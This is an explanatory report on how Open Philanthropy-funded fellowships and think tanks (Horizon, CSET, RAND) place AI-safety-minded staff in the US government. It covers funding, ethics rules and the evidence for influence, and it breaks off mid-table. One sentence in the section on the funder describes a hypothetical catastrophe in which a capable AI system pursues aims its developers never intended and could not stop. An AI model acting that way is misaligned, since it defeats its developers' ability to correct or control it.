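# Policy fellowships and think tanks that place AI-safety-minded staff in the US government

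## Why outside organisations pay for policy staff in Washington

Some people who work on technology policy in the United States government are paid by a scientific society, university, company or foundation. They work full time for a year or two in a senator's office, a congressional committee or a federal agency. Outside money also funds think tanks, which are research organisations that write proposals for officials and whose staff often become officials themselves. Both practices are decades old. In artificial intelligence (AI), much of the money since 2019 has come from one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which prioritises reducing the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It has supported the Horizon fellowship, which places people in Congress, agencies and think tanks; the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University; and technology policy work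 at RAND, a large, old think tank. Since 2023, journalists, officials and researchers have argued about how much this money has changed American AI policy.

### Who writes technology policy, and what they lack

Each member of Congress has a personal staff, in which one aide may cover technology and several other subjects. Committees have their own, usually more specialised, staff, who answer either to the committee's chair or to its senior member from the minority party. After Congress passes a law, agencies such as the Commerce Department write the detailed rules. The president's own staff, in bodies such as the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, coordinates the agencies and drafts executive orders.

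Congress therefore depends heavily on a fairly small number of aides. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) that parliamentary systems leave more policy development to civil servants, while the US Congress has to write the laws, and its members and their staff are seldom at the leading edge of science. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, told Transformer that aides now come to him saying their boss wants to do something on AI but has given them no other direction.

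Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on technology. Members at the time felt "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", as Representative Chuck Mosher put it. Committee leaders asked for studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers, memoranda and other products before Congress ended its funding in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). When it closed, the office cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money according to Transformer.

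Critics of the OTA objected to both its cost and the quality of its work. They found its reports too slow for the pace of legislation, and some found them biased or useful only to a narrow group of members. The most influential argument in 1995 was that the OTA duplicated work done elsewhere. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee, which thought that the Congressional Research Service, the in-house research arm of Congress, could probably take over many of the OTA's duties.

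From 2002 Congress directed only some of the OTA's work to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor, which had produced 16 technology assessments by 2019. The OTA had averaged more than 30 products a year, though many were short papers, so the two counts are not directly comparable. In 2019 the GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team with 49 staff and a plan to reach 140, and the team has since passed 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing". Congress never repealed the OTA's founding statute and could revive the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final spending act left it out. Zach Graves, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, puts the cost of a modern equivalent closer to $100 million a year.

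Staff losses and uncompetitive pay make the shortage worse. House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, according to Brookings Institution figures cited by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and their rivals offer AI specialists salaries and stock that Congress cannot match. These companies are also willing to brief congressional staff themselves. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google spent $16.5 million, though not all of it was on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million.

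A privately paid fellow helps with this at no cost to the office. One fellow described the attraction as "a year's worth of free work from some very competent people". Fellowships don't close the pay gap with industry, however. In an earlier review, *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* (2016), POGO found that most Senate fellows earned far less than even permanent Senate staff.

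Outside organisations have offered that free work for half a century. The American Association for the Advancement of Science lists congressional and agency fellows back to 1973, and the engineers' association IEEE-USA has placed them since 1974. TechCongress is a closer model for the AI programmes. Travis Moore, a former House aide, founded the nonprofit after technology questions began to overwhelm him. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that it has put 140 technologists into congressional offices, and Moore says two-thirds of them moved into public service or nonprofit work afterwards. Victoria Houed, a fellow who went to the office of the Speaker of the House, told the newspaper that a member's committee, seniority and place in the leadership all matter more than "whether or not you have good ideas", which is a reason to look first at which office a fellow joins.

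Few people defend the arrangement as ideal. Kosar approves of the fellowships but asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire itself. Remco Zwetsloot, the co-founder of Horizon, has said he hopes programmes like his will one day be unnecessary.

### The legal routes

Agencies and congressional offices take in outsiders under different laws, which press accounts have conflated. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), the best-known investigation of Open Philanthropy's network, reported that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government". The Act does allow this for federal agencies, but it is hard to find anything in the statute that extends it to Capitol Hill.

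The IPA covers assignments to a "Federal agency". The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title defines that term to cover executive agencies, military departments, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. The definition does not list members' offices or committees. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office seems unlike the bodies listed. On a plain reading, the IPA does not apply to fellows in members' offices and committees, who serve under House or Senate rules.

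An IPA assignment works like a loan of staff between two employers. Universities and federally funded research centres can lend staff, as can a nonprofit if one of its principal functions is advisory, research, educational or similar work for governments, or for universities concerned with public management. The receiving agency certifies that the nonprofit qualifies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) requires the person to have already held a career position with the lender for at least 90 days. The assignment runs for up to two years, and the parties can extend it for two more.

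A written agreement sets the borrowed employee's duties, salary and supervisor. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost; OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, its guidance for agencies, advises that the side that benefits more should pay the larger share. The employee may lead projects and assign work but may not rate or discipline federal staff. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies, including the ban on taking part in matters in which the home organisation has a financial interest. OPM also tells agencies not to offer these people permanent posts, which is in tension with the aims of any programme that hopes its people will stay in government. The agency keeps a copy of the agreement and reports to OPM on request, but the regulations do not require anything to be published.

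In 1977 the House banned "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that supplements a member's official budget, and its ethics committee soon extended the ban to donated labour. The committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellows. An office may accept one from an established mid-career programme if the programme mainly benefits the fellow's education and gives no "undue advantage" to special interests. The sponsor should be willing to confirm its role in writing. The member may choose the fellow but may not raise money for the programme.

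The member or committee hosting a fellow directs the fellow's work and must not assign duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, beyond what the fellow learns. For example, the manual allows a scientist to spend a year with the Science Committee while her employer, a drug company, pays her, as long as she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. Fellows must follow the House's conduct rules, although the House Ethics Committee concedes that the House cannot technically enforce them against people who are not its employees. Fellows may not carry House business cards.

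In the Senate, the supervising senator decides whether a fellowship is mainly educational, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's quick guide for office administrators (2021). Under Rule 41 in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, anyone who works full time for more than 90 days in a year on outside pay must agree in writing to the Senate's code of conduct. The same rule requires the supervisor to report who pays the fellow and how much, at the start, every quarter and at the end. The senator or, for committee staff, the chair or senior minority member signs the form, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), which is open to the public. Fellows paid at least $132,552 a year (the 2021 threshold) must also file a statement of their own finances.

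The House has no equivalent report, so nobody outside can count its fellows or see who pays them. The Senate's rules have not been fully followed. POGO read 442 reports from 2016 to 2018 and found that about 14 per cent left out the source of the pay. It then checked 230 Senate placements from the science association's alumni list and found both required forms for only 30 per cent. POGO's two reviews disagree about how many of the older forms lacked a source (27 per cent in one, 16 per cent in the other), so its figures need some caution, but the low filing rate is separate evidence of poor compliance.

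Even a perfect form lists only the body that pays the fellow, which does not have to name its own donors. This matters a good deal for AI, where a correct report on a Horizon fellow could include Horizon and never mention Open Philanthropy.

The conflict rules have a similar gap. They work well for a drug company, whose interest in a bill is easy to see. But a foundation that supports a bill because it believes the bill will prevent a disaster gains no money when it passes, so it is hard to tell from the rules whether the foundation "benefits".

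### The funder, the movement and the worry

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It influences Washington through the organisations it funds. Its spokesman Mike Levine told Politico in 2023 that many of them "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". It had financial and personal ties to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, which critics regard as a conflict of interest.

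The grantmaker is closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do the most good. A person who takes the idea seriously may conclude that a junior post in the right Senate office does more good than a large donation. Many effective altruists prioritise catastrophic risks from AI because they think even a small chance of an immense loss deserves a great deal of effort. The movement has followers at the leading AI companies. It is also still associated with its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

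The possible catastrophes include an AI model helping someone to make a biological weapon, and a very capable system pursuing aims that its developers never intended and could not stop. In May 2023 a number of AI company figures signed a public letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". Others thought this a distraction, including Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who feared that it would draw lawmakers away from the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that existing systems already caused. A RAND spokesman answered that analysts can discuss both. Much of this disagreement depends on whether Congress has attention for more than one AI law. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped to write the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought that Congress would act once and then move on, in which case time spent on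 extinction would be taken from every other AI issue.

"Safety-minded" is an imperfect term for people who give priority to preventing such catastrophes. It is a fair description of Open Philanthropy, but a much less reliable one of everyone whose salary traces back to Open Philanthropy. Horizon and its funder both say that they do not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, and Zwetsloot says that the fellows disagree with one another about it. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but said that the programme expected no particular worldview. Even without screening, the fellows could be like-minded, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply. Calling a particular fellow safety-minded requires evidence about that person, such as what they have written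 or chosen to work on, not just who funds their salary.

### Four levels of influence

Claims about influence in Washington often shift in meaning from "they had someone in the room" to "they wrote the law". A hypothetical example helps to distinguish the two.

Suppose a foundation pays a former security engineer to spend a year working with a senator on the Commerce Committee. She has presence, meaning a desk, a pass and a form on file that records who pays her. In March she writes a memo proposing that AI developers report any theft of their models to the government within 72 hours. She is heard when the senator's legislative director reads the memo and the senator asks a witness about the idea at a hearing. In June the senator adopts her proposal by introducing a bill that includes the 72-hour duty.

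Her counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without her. If the committee's lawyers had already borrowed a 72-hour clause from an older cybersecurity bill, her memo changed nothing, even though the sequence of memo, hearing and bill suggests that it did. If the lawyers had planned on 30 days, she shortened the time limit. If nobody else in the building had thought about stolen models, the clause exists because of her.

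Each level needs its own evidence. Staff lists are enough to show presence, and emails or hearing records can establish that someone listened. Showing adoption requires comparing texts and checking which came first. For the last level, a researcher has to work out what the other people involved would otherwise have done, which they rarely record.

A person can also have counterfactual influence without adoption. If the engineer had talked the senator out of a badly drafted clause in April, she would have changed the bill without leaving a trace in its text. The foundation's counterfactual influence may differ from hers. Without its money, the senator might have taken a TechCongress fellow, another engineer with much the same training, who might have written much the same memo.

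## The Horizon fellowship: selection, placement and reported results

The Horizon fellowship began with a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, who had a doctorate in political science and had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, helped launch CSET and was recruiting its staff in 2019. Many of the people he met knew AI very well but had never worked in policy, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he tried to direct the technologists elsewhere but knew of very few programmes to send them to.

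Open Philanthropy, the main funder of CSET, agreed to support a fellowship on a trial basis. Zwetsloot had no nonprofit to receive the money and had never run one, so Open Philanthropy incubated the project and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. He says he ran it independently and that the relationship was "really hands-off". After one round, he was satisfied that enough hosts and technologists were willing to take part. The project became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with Zwetsloot as executive director and Joan Gass as managing director.

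The new organisation had two employees in 2022, Zwetsloot and Gass, and spent $222,005, according to Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a copy of the nonprofit's tax data. It spent about $35,000 of that on training fellows and nothing on paying them, so Open Philanthropy's money must have reached the first class without passing through Horizon's accounts. The return lists three voting board members, one of them independent.

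### Where the money comes from

| Year | Income | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.94 million | $0.22 million | $11.81 million |
| 2023 | $4.35 million | $4.21 million | $11.90 million |
| 2024 | $13.09 million | $5.24 million | $20.02 million |

These totals come from Horizon's tax returns. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first independent year. That figure doesn't match any of the calendar-year totals and probably covers twelve months starting in late 2022.

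Open Philanthropy was Horizon's only funder in 2022, though Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that the plan was always for it to be one of several. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles grants from the donors' tax filings, lists $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Together these equal exactly Horizon's total income for 2022. Grantable dates the larger grant to 2023, but that cannot be right, because Horizon received only $3.93 million in donations that year, according to Cause IQ, another compiler of tax data.

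Horizon's tax return confirms the amount of the Good Ventures grant, although the public copy omits donors' names. To show that it has broad public support, a charity of this type may count each donor's gifts only up to 2 per cent of the charity's total support. Horizon's limit in 2022 was $238,760, and it reported $11,599,230 in gifts above that limit. If one donor gave all of the excess, that donor gave $11,837,990 in total, which is exactly the amount of the Good Ventures grant.

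Horizon's funding is much harder to trace after 2022. Grantable's list accounts for only $140,000 of the donations Horizon received in 2023. The list also includes a $6.45 million grant from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, dated 2022, but this doesn't match Horizon's income. The two Open Philanthropy grants already account for all of its 2022 income, and $6.45 million is more than it received in all of 2023.

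In 2024 about $11.2 million, or 86 per cent of Horizon's income, seems to have come through three charities that manage donor-advised funds: National Philanthropic Trust, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy. A donor puts money into such a fund, takes the tax deduction and later recommends where the money should go. Tax filings list the charity that manages the fund instead of the donor, so the 2024 money could be from Moskovitz and Tuna, from people with no connection to them, or from both. The filings to 2024 therefore cannot show whether Horizon still depends almost wholly on Open Philanthropy or has outgrown it.

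Horizon says that it takes no policy positions, and it reported no lobbying in 2022. Its policy is to refuse money from donors who seem to want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. This would rule out a donor who wanted a particular bill passed, but it might not rule out one who wanted more people in government who understand the dangers of AI, which is closer to what Open Philanthropy's critics have in mind.

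### From application to desk

Applications for the 2027 cohort closed on 30 August 2026. According to Horizon's call, as reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, candidates choose between three tracks: Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Junior fellows, who typically have no doctorate and less than three years of full-time work, can go only to think tanks. The middle level, "fellow", is for people with a doctorate or at least three years of relevant work. For 2027 Horizon has added senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years' experience, much of it in leadership.

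Candidates answer written questions, sit interviews, provide references and take a short paid work test. Horizon looks for knowledge of a technology, which can come from a job, research, coursework or "deep self-study", and does not require policy experience. Past fellows include engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors, and some came straight from large AI companies. In response to worries about a revolving door, Zwetsloot said that former employees do not necessarily support those companies and that some are quite critical of them. Horizon's 2022 tax return mentions a conflict-of-interest policy for selecting fellows, but not what the policy requires.

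Horizon plans to make most of its offers by the end of November 2026. From January to March the new fellows train remotely and part-time while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in the field.

Matching takes up April and May. Fellows decide which offices to pursue, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive more than one offer. A fellow who wants to influence AI law can therefore aim for a committee that writes it, without Horizon or its funders steering anyone there. But an office that technologists find unappealing may get no help, even if it badly needs it.

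Most placements start in the summer. Junior fellows serve six months and the others twelve, with the possibility of a second term. In 2023 Zwetsloot said a fellow could spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or an agency, or the other way round. Horizon pays the salary, while the host supervises and directs all the work. Horizon checks in occasionally to offer career advice and, near the end, to help fellows find a permanent job.

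| Base salary | 2023 | 2026 cohort | 2027 cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | $70,000 | $75,000 | $78,000 |
| Fellow | $105,000 | $113,000 | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | none | none | $190,000 or more |

The salaries are annual rates. Fellows in the 2027 cohort also get $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. For the 2026 cohort, Grantable lists $15,000 towards health care and the same amounts for development and moving. From the 2026 cohort to the 2027 cohort, base pay rose by 4 per cent for junior fellows and 15 per cent for mid-level fellows.

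Rising pay is in some tension with Zwetsloot's original reasoning. Defending a salary of $105,000 in 2023, he said that Horizon had to choose people who would accept public-sector salaries in the long run, and that paying too much would attract people who wouldn't.

In the summer of 2026 Horizon also recruited for a much better-paid AI Rapid Response Fellowship. It pays established professionals $170,000 to $200,000 or more and the most senior at least $250,000 (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). These fellows work on AI security, only in executive branch offices, and start as soon as possible. They must be US citizens. Horizon prefers applicants who hold or have held a security clearance and encourages people who have already worked in government to apply.

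The ordinary fellowship is meant to turn technologists into public servants, while the new Rapid Response fellowship is meant to fill urgent gaps with people who need little training. The number of Rapid Response fellows who end up in policy careers would be a poor measure of the programme's success, since many will have had such careers already.

### How many fellows, and where they go

By January 2026 Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing another 35, its largest cohort so far. These figures come from the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job notice *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Horizon also reports there that cohorts had more than doubled in size since the launch, which implies that the first had at most about 17 people. It separately states that the fellowship has helped "100+" experts fill policy roles. The two totals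 agree if the larger one includes the 2026 fellows, who were still in training.

Horizon's notices name many of the hosts but do not give the number of fellows in each branch of government. The named hosts include the Departments of Commerce and State, the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the Carnegie Endowment and the Foundation for American Innovation. The breakdown matters because fellows on a committee may work on a bill itself, while fellows at think tanks write proposals that officials may ignore. Without it, the total of about 115 fellows does not show whether many or few of them worked in Congress.

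The subjects vary too. Most fellows have worked on AI or biotechnology, but Zwetsloot's examples in 2023 included checking AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and Russian biotechnology research. When asked for highlights of the first year, he chose a fellow who had helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free Covid tests and masks. That placement does not seem like an attempt to steer AI policy.

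If all 35 fellows in the 2026 cohort were mid-level and served a full year, their salaries and stipends would cost up to $4.7 million, nearly as much as Horizon's total spending in 2024. Horizon can afford this for some time, because it ended 2024 with assets equal to almost four years of spending at that year's rate. According to the job notice, the main limit on growth was the number of Horizon's own staff.

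### The Career Accelerator

Horizon also helps people who are not ready for a full-time placement, or don't want one. Its Career Accelerator, launched in April 2025, is a part-time remote programme for people seeking work in AI policy. The 2026–27 round lasts nine months, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Participants get a mentor, help with applications, introductions to hiring managers and notice of unadvertised jobs. The optional training takes up to five hours a week for the first four to six weeks, and everything else usually takes less than two hours a week.

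Participants can also request up to $100,000 each for courses, a move to Washington for a particular job, or living costs during unpaid or badly paid policy work. Most grants so far have probably been far below the maximum. Horizon committed about $400,000 over the first two cohorts, which had more than 60 participants in total. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, another job notice, mentions 15 approved grants, or roughly $27,000 per grant. Horizon planned to expand to between 100 and 150 participants and more than $1 million in grants a year.

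Counting only Horizon's fellows would understate its presence in Congress. A student who lives on one of the grants during an unpaid internship in a House office is there partly thanks to Horizon, but would not appear on a list of fellows.

Horizon's other services reach more people and are even harder to assess. It runs a careers website with more than 150,000 users, and by early 2026 it had supported over 1,000 people through events, advice and headhunting. It attributes "many dozens" of job changes to that work.

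### What Horizon reports about its alumni

Horizon has published several figures for the share of fellows who stay in policy, and they appear to conflict. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's mid-2025 call for applicants, put the share at 100 per cent. Horizon's January 2026 job notice gave it as "a large majority", and the summer 2026 call for the 2027 cohort gives "over 90%".

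Much of the difference may come from the definition. The 2025 figure covers alumni who went into full-time policy and public service jobs "or to graduate programs", with RAND's graduate school as one example. The 2026 figure covers only full-time roles in policy and government. Under that definition, a few alumni returning to university would lower the rate from 100 per cent to somewhere in the nineties, even if nobody had left for industry. Time probably contributed too, since each new class adds alumni who might leave the field.

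The numbers are small enough that a handful of people could explain the change. If Horizon had 60 alumni, for example, six in graduate school would be enough to lower the figure from 100 per cent to 90. Horizon does not give the number of alumni behind either percentage, and it is unclear when it counts them. Someone who took a job at the State Department after the fellowship and left for an AI company two years later could still be among the 90 per cent.

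The "over 90%" figure counts fellows who stay in policy, whether inside or outside government. It includes a fellow who spends a year at a think tank and then joins its staff, as well as one who becomes a permanent committee aide. Both outcomes may be valuable, but taking the figure to mean that nearly all fellows become public servants would overestimate Horizon's presence in government, possibly by a lot.

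The other headline figure is the matching rate, which Horizon gave as 100 per cent in January 2026 and "nearly 100%" later that year. This is good evidence that Horizon selects and prepares people whom hosts want. But hosts get fellows free, and an office may accept someone it would never pay for. The share of hosts that later hired their fellow on their own budget would measure the fellows' usefulness much better, but Horizon's calls and job notices do not include it.

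### How TechCongress and the science fellowships compare

TechCongress places all of its fellows in Congress for one year. Travis Moore modelled it on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's fellowships for health professionals. He told Roll Call that when he was planning it in 2013 and 2014, most people in the technology industry doubted that anyone would give up a high salary to put on a tie and work in a congressional office.

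TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 members of the 2026 class with their offices and subjects, though Roll Call counted 16. Ten work in the House and five in the Senate. Eight serve Democrats and six serve Republicans, while the entry for the House Appropriations Committee gives no party. Nine have AI among their subjects, and the others work on areas such as privacy, energy, export controls and the committee's own procedures.

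Moore's figure of two-thirds moving into public service or nonprofit work is much lower than Horizon's, though this doesn't show that Horizon is better at keeping people. A shared definition might widen the gap, because TechCongress counts work at nonprofits in general, not just policy jobs. But Horizon tries to choose people who want a long career in policy, whereas a technologist may join TechCongress for an interesting year away from industry. TechCongress was also in its eleventh year when Moore gave the figure, and its early fellows have had far longer to change their minds than Horizon's, whose first class finished only in 2023.

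The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) fellowships are harder to compare because they recruit mainly scientists and engineers with doctorates, many of whom have a university or laboratory career to return to. A scientist who goes back to her laboratory after a year in the Senate but still answers her old office's questions may be a success for AAAS, though she would probably count as a loss in Horizon's figures. Outsiders can at least check the association's Senate placements in its alumni list, as POGO did.

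Horizon has also funded the other two programmes, giving $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another compilation of tax data. Its largest listed grant, $544,000, went to the Federation of American Scientists. Grantable's figures imply that Horizon gave away about $1.1 million in 2023, roughly a quarter of what it spent that year. If those grants paid for additional fellows elsewhere, a count of Horizon's own fellows understates how many it has funded. The grants also make TechCongress and the AAAS less useful as examples of what would happen without Horizon.

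### What a retention rate cannot show

The number of people Horizon has brought into policy depends on what its fellows would have done without the fellowship, which even a perfectly accurate retention rate would not measure.

Suppose 100 people complete the fellowship and 90 of them stay in policy, a retention rate of 90 per cent. If 60 of the 100 would have entered policy anyway, through TechCongress, a graduate degree or an ordinary job application, the programme added 30 people. With the same retention rate, it added five if 85 would have entered policy anyway, and 70 if only 20 would have.

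The choice of baseline also changes the apparent cost. At the 2027 rates, a mid-level fellow costs up to $153,000 for a year in salary and stipends, so 100 of them would cost up to $15.3 million. That is $170,000 for each of the 90 who stay, but $510,000 for each of the 30 whom the programme added. Neither figure includes Horizon's staff and training costs. The host offices would also get 100 years of skilled work, which has some value even if every fellow then leaves for industry.

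Anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of Horizon's fellows could plausibly have entered policy without the fellowship, which is too wide a range to be much help to a donor. Zwetsloot's experience at CSET suggests that good technologists struggled to get in. Government hiring is slow, and fewer than 1 per cent of people who complete AI doctorates go into government, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated evaluation by Founders Pledge, a group that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. But that figure covers everyone with an AI doctorate, including the many who never considered government. Horizon's fellows wanted a policy career enough to go through several rounds of selection, and Horizon chose them partly for that commitment, so the share who would have entered policy anyway must be far higher than 1 per cent.

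Lars Erik Schonander, a TechCongress fellow whom Roll Call interviewed, is an example of the problem. He already worked in policy before his fellowship, briefing congressional staff on technology at the Foundation for American Innovation. He then spent a year with the Senate Small Business Committee, which he says taught him what policymaking involves in a way that briefing staff had not. The year may well have made him better at his work. But if he stayed in policy afterwards, he would raise the programme's retention rate even though the programme had not brought him into the field.

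Founders Pledge interviewed "several" current and former fellows and several other people in Washington policy. All the fellows felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay. This is weak evidence against the most pessimistic baseline. People who have just had a job and a salary from a programme are likely to speak well of it, and a programme can affect someone's decision without changing the outcome. Founders Pledge also had no comparison group and does not report how it chose its interviewees.

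Founders Pledge's other evidence is placement and retention rates like those Horizon reports. At the time, Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows, everyone it selected had found a host, and everyone who had finished was still in policy or public service. Founders Pledge concedes that it was "too early to confidently evaluate" the effect on careers, but calls Horizon one of the best bets in its area. That can be a reasonable judgement for a donor who trusts the team and is willing to take risks, but it is not a finding that the fellowship works. Founders Pledge also argued that extra money would produce extra impact, which looks less certain now that Horizon has large savings and too few staff to expand faster.

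Horizon could run a better study without much difficulty. It interviews and tests its applicants, so it should know who narrowly missed a place, and it could follow those people for several years alongside the ones it accepted. If 90 per cent of the fellows and 60 per cent of the near misses ended up in policy, Horizon could fairly attribute most of the difference to the fellowship. With about 35 people in each group, a gap of 30 percentage points would be clear, but a gap of 15 would be hard to distinguish from chance, so Horizon would probably need to combine several cohorts.

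The study should record when participants start policy jobs as well as which jobs they take. One participant in the Career Accelerator, whom Horizon quotes in its advertising, had expected a move into policy in Washington to take years but managed it within months. If that person would have made the move by 2029 anyway, the programme added a few years of policy work. In a fast-moving field those could be the years that matter most, but a count of people who would never otherwise have entered policy would leave them out.

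During the fellowship, outside money pays for an additional post in the office. But many policy jobs would exist whoever filled them, so a former fellow who afterwards becomes a committee's technology aide takes a job that somebody else would have held. Horizon may then have changed who advises the committee without adding an adviser, and its effect on policy depends on how the former fellow's advice differs from what the next candidate would have given.

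## CSET and RAND: the money, the research and the people who moved into government

A think tank can reach officials without placing anyone in their offices, because its staff publish research, brief aides and testify at hearings. Some staff also become officials themselves. CSET planned for all of this from the start. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which explains the grant that launched CSET, lists goals that include producing reports "with practical policy options" and training people for "key roles within the policy community". By that standard, an analyst who left for the White House after two years would count as a success.

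Research is often most useful when it exists before anyone asks for it. An official who must decide by Friday which computer chips to restrict has no time to commission a study, but she can use a table of chip specifications published last year. Jeff Alstott, a former White House official who set up RAND's technology policy centre, talked in ChinaTalk's *How Facts Matter for Tech Policymaking* about how spreadsheets on chips and energy change decisions at the White House and the Pentagon. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, but the claim is plausible. Such influence is hard to trace because an official can use a table without mentioning it.

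### One donor and one director

CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Open Philanthropy valued his standing in government and his outlook. Matheny had worked for years in global health, and the funder thought he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible with limited money and was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology.

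*Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019) announced Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET of $55 million over five years in February 2019. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. Open Philanthropy expected governments to eventually make large decisions about AI whose details nobody could foresee in 2019, so it thought good advice was worth paying for early. It also thought that national security officials worried too much about keeping a technological lead and too little about accidents and arms races.

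Open Philanthropy also worried that useful advice might not yet be possible because advanced AI was so poorly understood, and that CSET might draw attention to AI and bring on regulation too early, which could do harm. The second concern doesn't fit well with the later charge that Open Philanthropy created a Washington network to get AI regulated, although the technology changed a great deal between 2019 and 2023 and the funder may have changed its mind.

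Open Philanthropy's other worry was that Matheny might leave, and it wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if he did. He left for the White House in 2021, but that August the funder committed another $38.92 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*.

CSET put the 2021 increase at $42 million. The two figures differ by about $3 million, perhaps because the two sides counted different things. Good Ventures also lists an $8 million grant, made while Matheny was still director, that is missing from Politico's 2023 account. Open Philanthropy's three rounds of funding total between $102 million and $105 million, which agrees with CSET's own total of "more than $100 million" for 2019 to 2025.

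Other donors gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation gave $2 million over two years for a programme on AI and cybersecurity, covering attack, defence and the risk of accidents in cyber operations (*Georgetown University*). The Public Interest Technology University Network also contributed.

By late 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports, on subjects including military AI, robotics patents and ways of using AI with small amounts of data. Its studies of the chip supply chain later became important in the debate over export controls. More than 70 Georgetown students had worked on the reports as research assistants. CSET said that the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service had cited its work. A citation is good evidence that somebody read a report, but not that the report changed a decision, because officials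 also cite research to support decisions they have already made.

Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny, argued that long-term funding let researchers choose important topics without owing a sponsor a particular product every few months. Tessa Baker of CSET told Politico in 2023 that the centre had "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations. Two years earlier she had told a student newspaper that the funder could trust CSET to pursue the mission set out in the grant agreement (The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). These statements can both be true, because the donor and the university agree on a broad mission and CSET then decides what to study and recommend. A think tank in this position has a lot of day-to-day freedom, but its staff know that one donor can decline to renew the funding.

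The money was meant to last through 2025, so in late 2026 CSET must be relying on newer grants, savings or both. The older grants cannot be used to estimate how much of its current budget comes from Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name. Helen Toner became interim executive director in 2025. She had been CSET's first director of strategy and, before that, an analyst at Open Philanthropy.

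### From CSET to the White House

Several of CSET's best-known staff joined the Biden administration within about two years of its founding.

| Person | At CSET | In the Biden administration | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | 2021–22: led technology and national security policy at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy | President of RAND from July 2022 |
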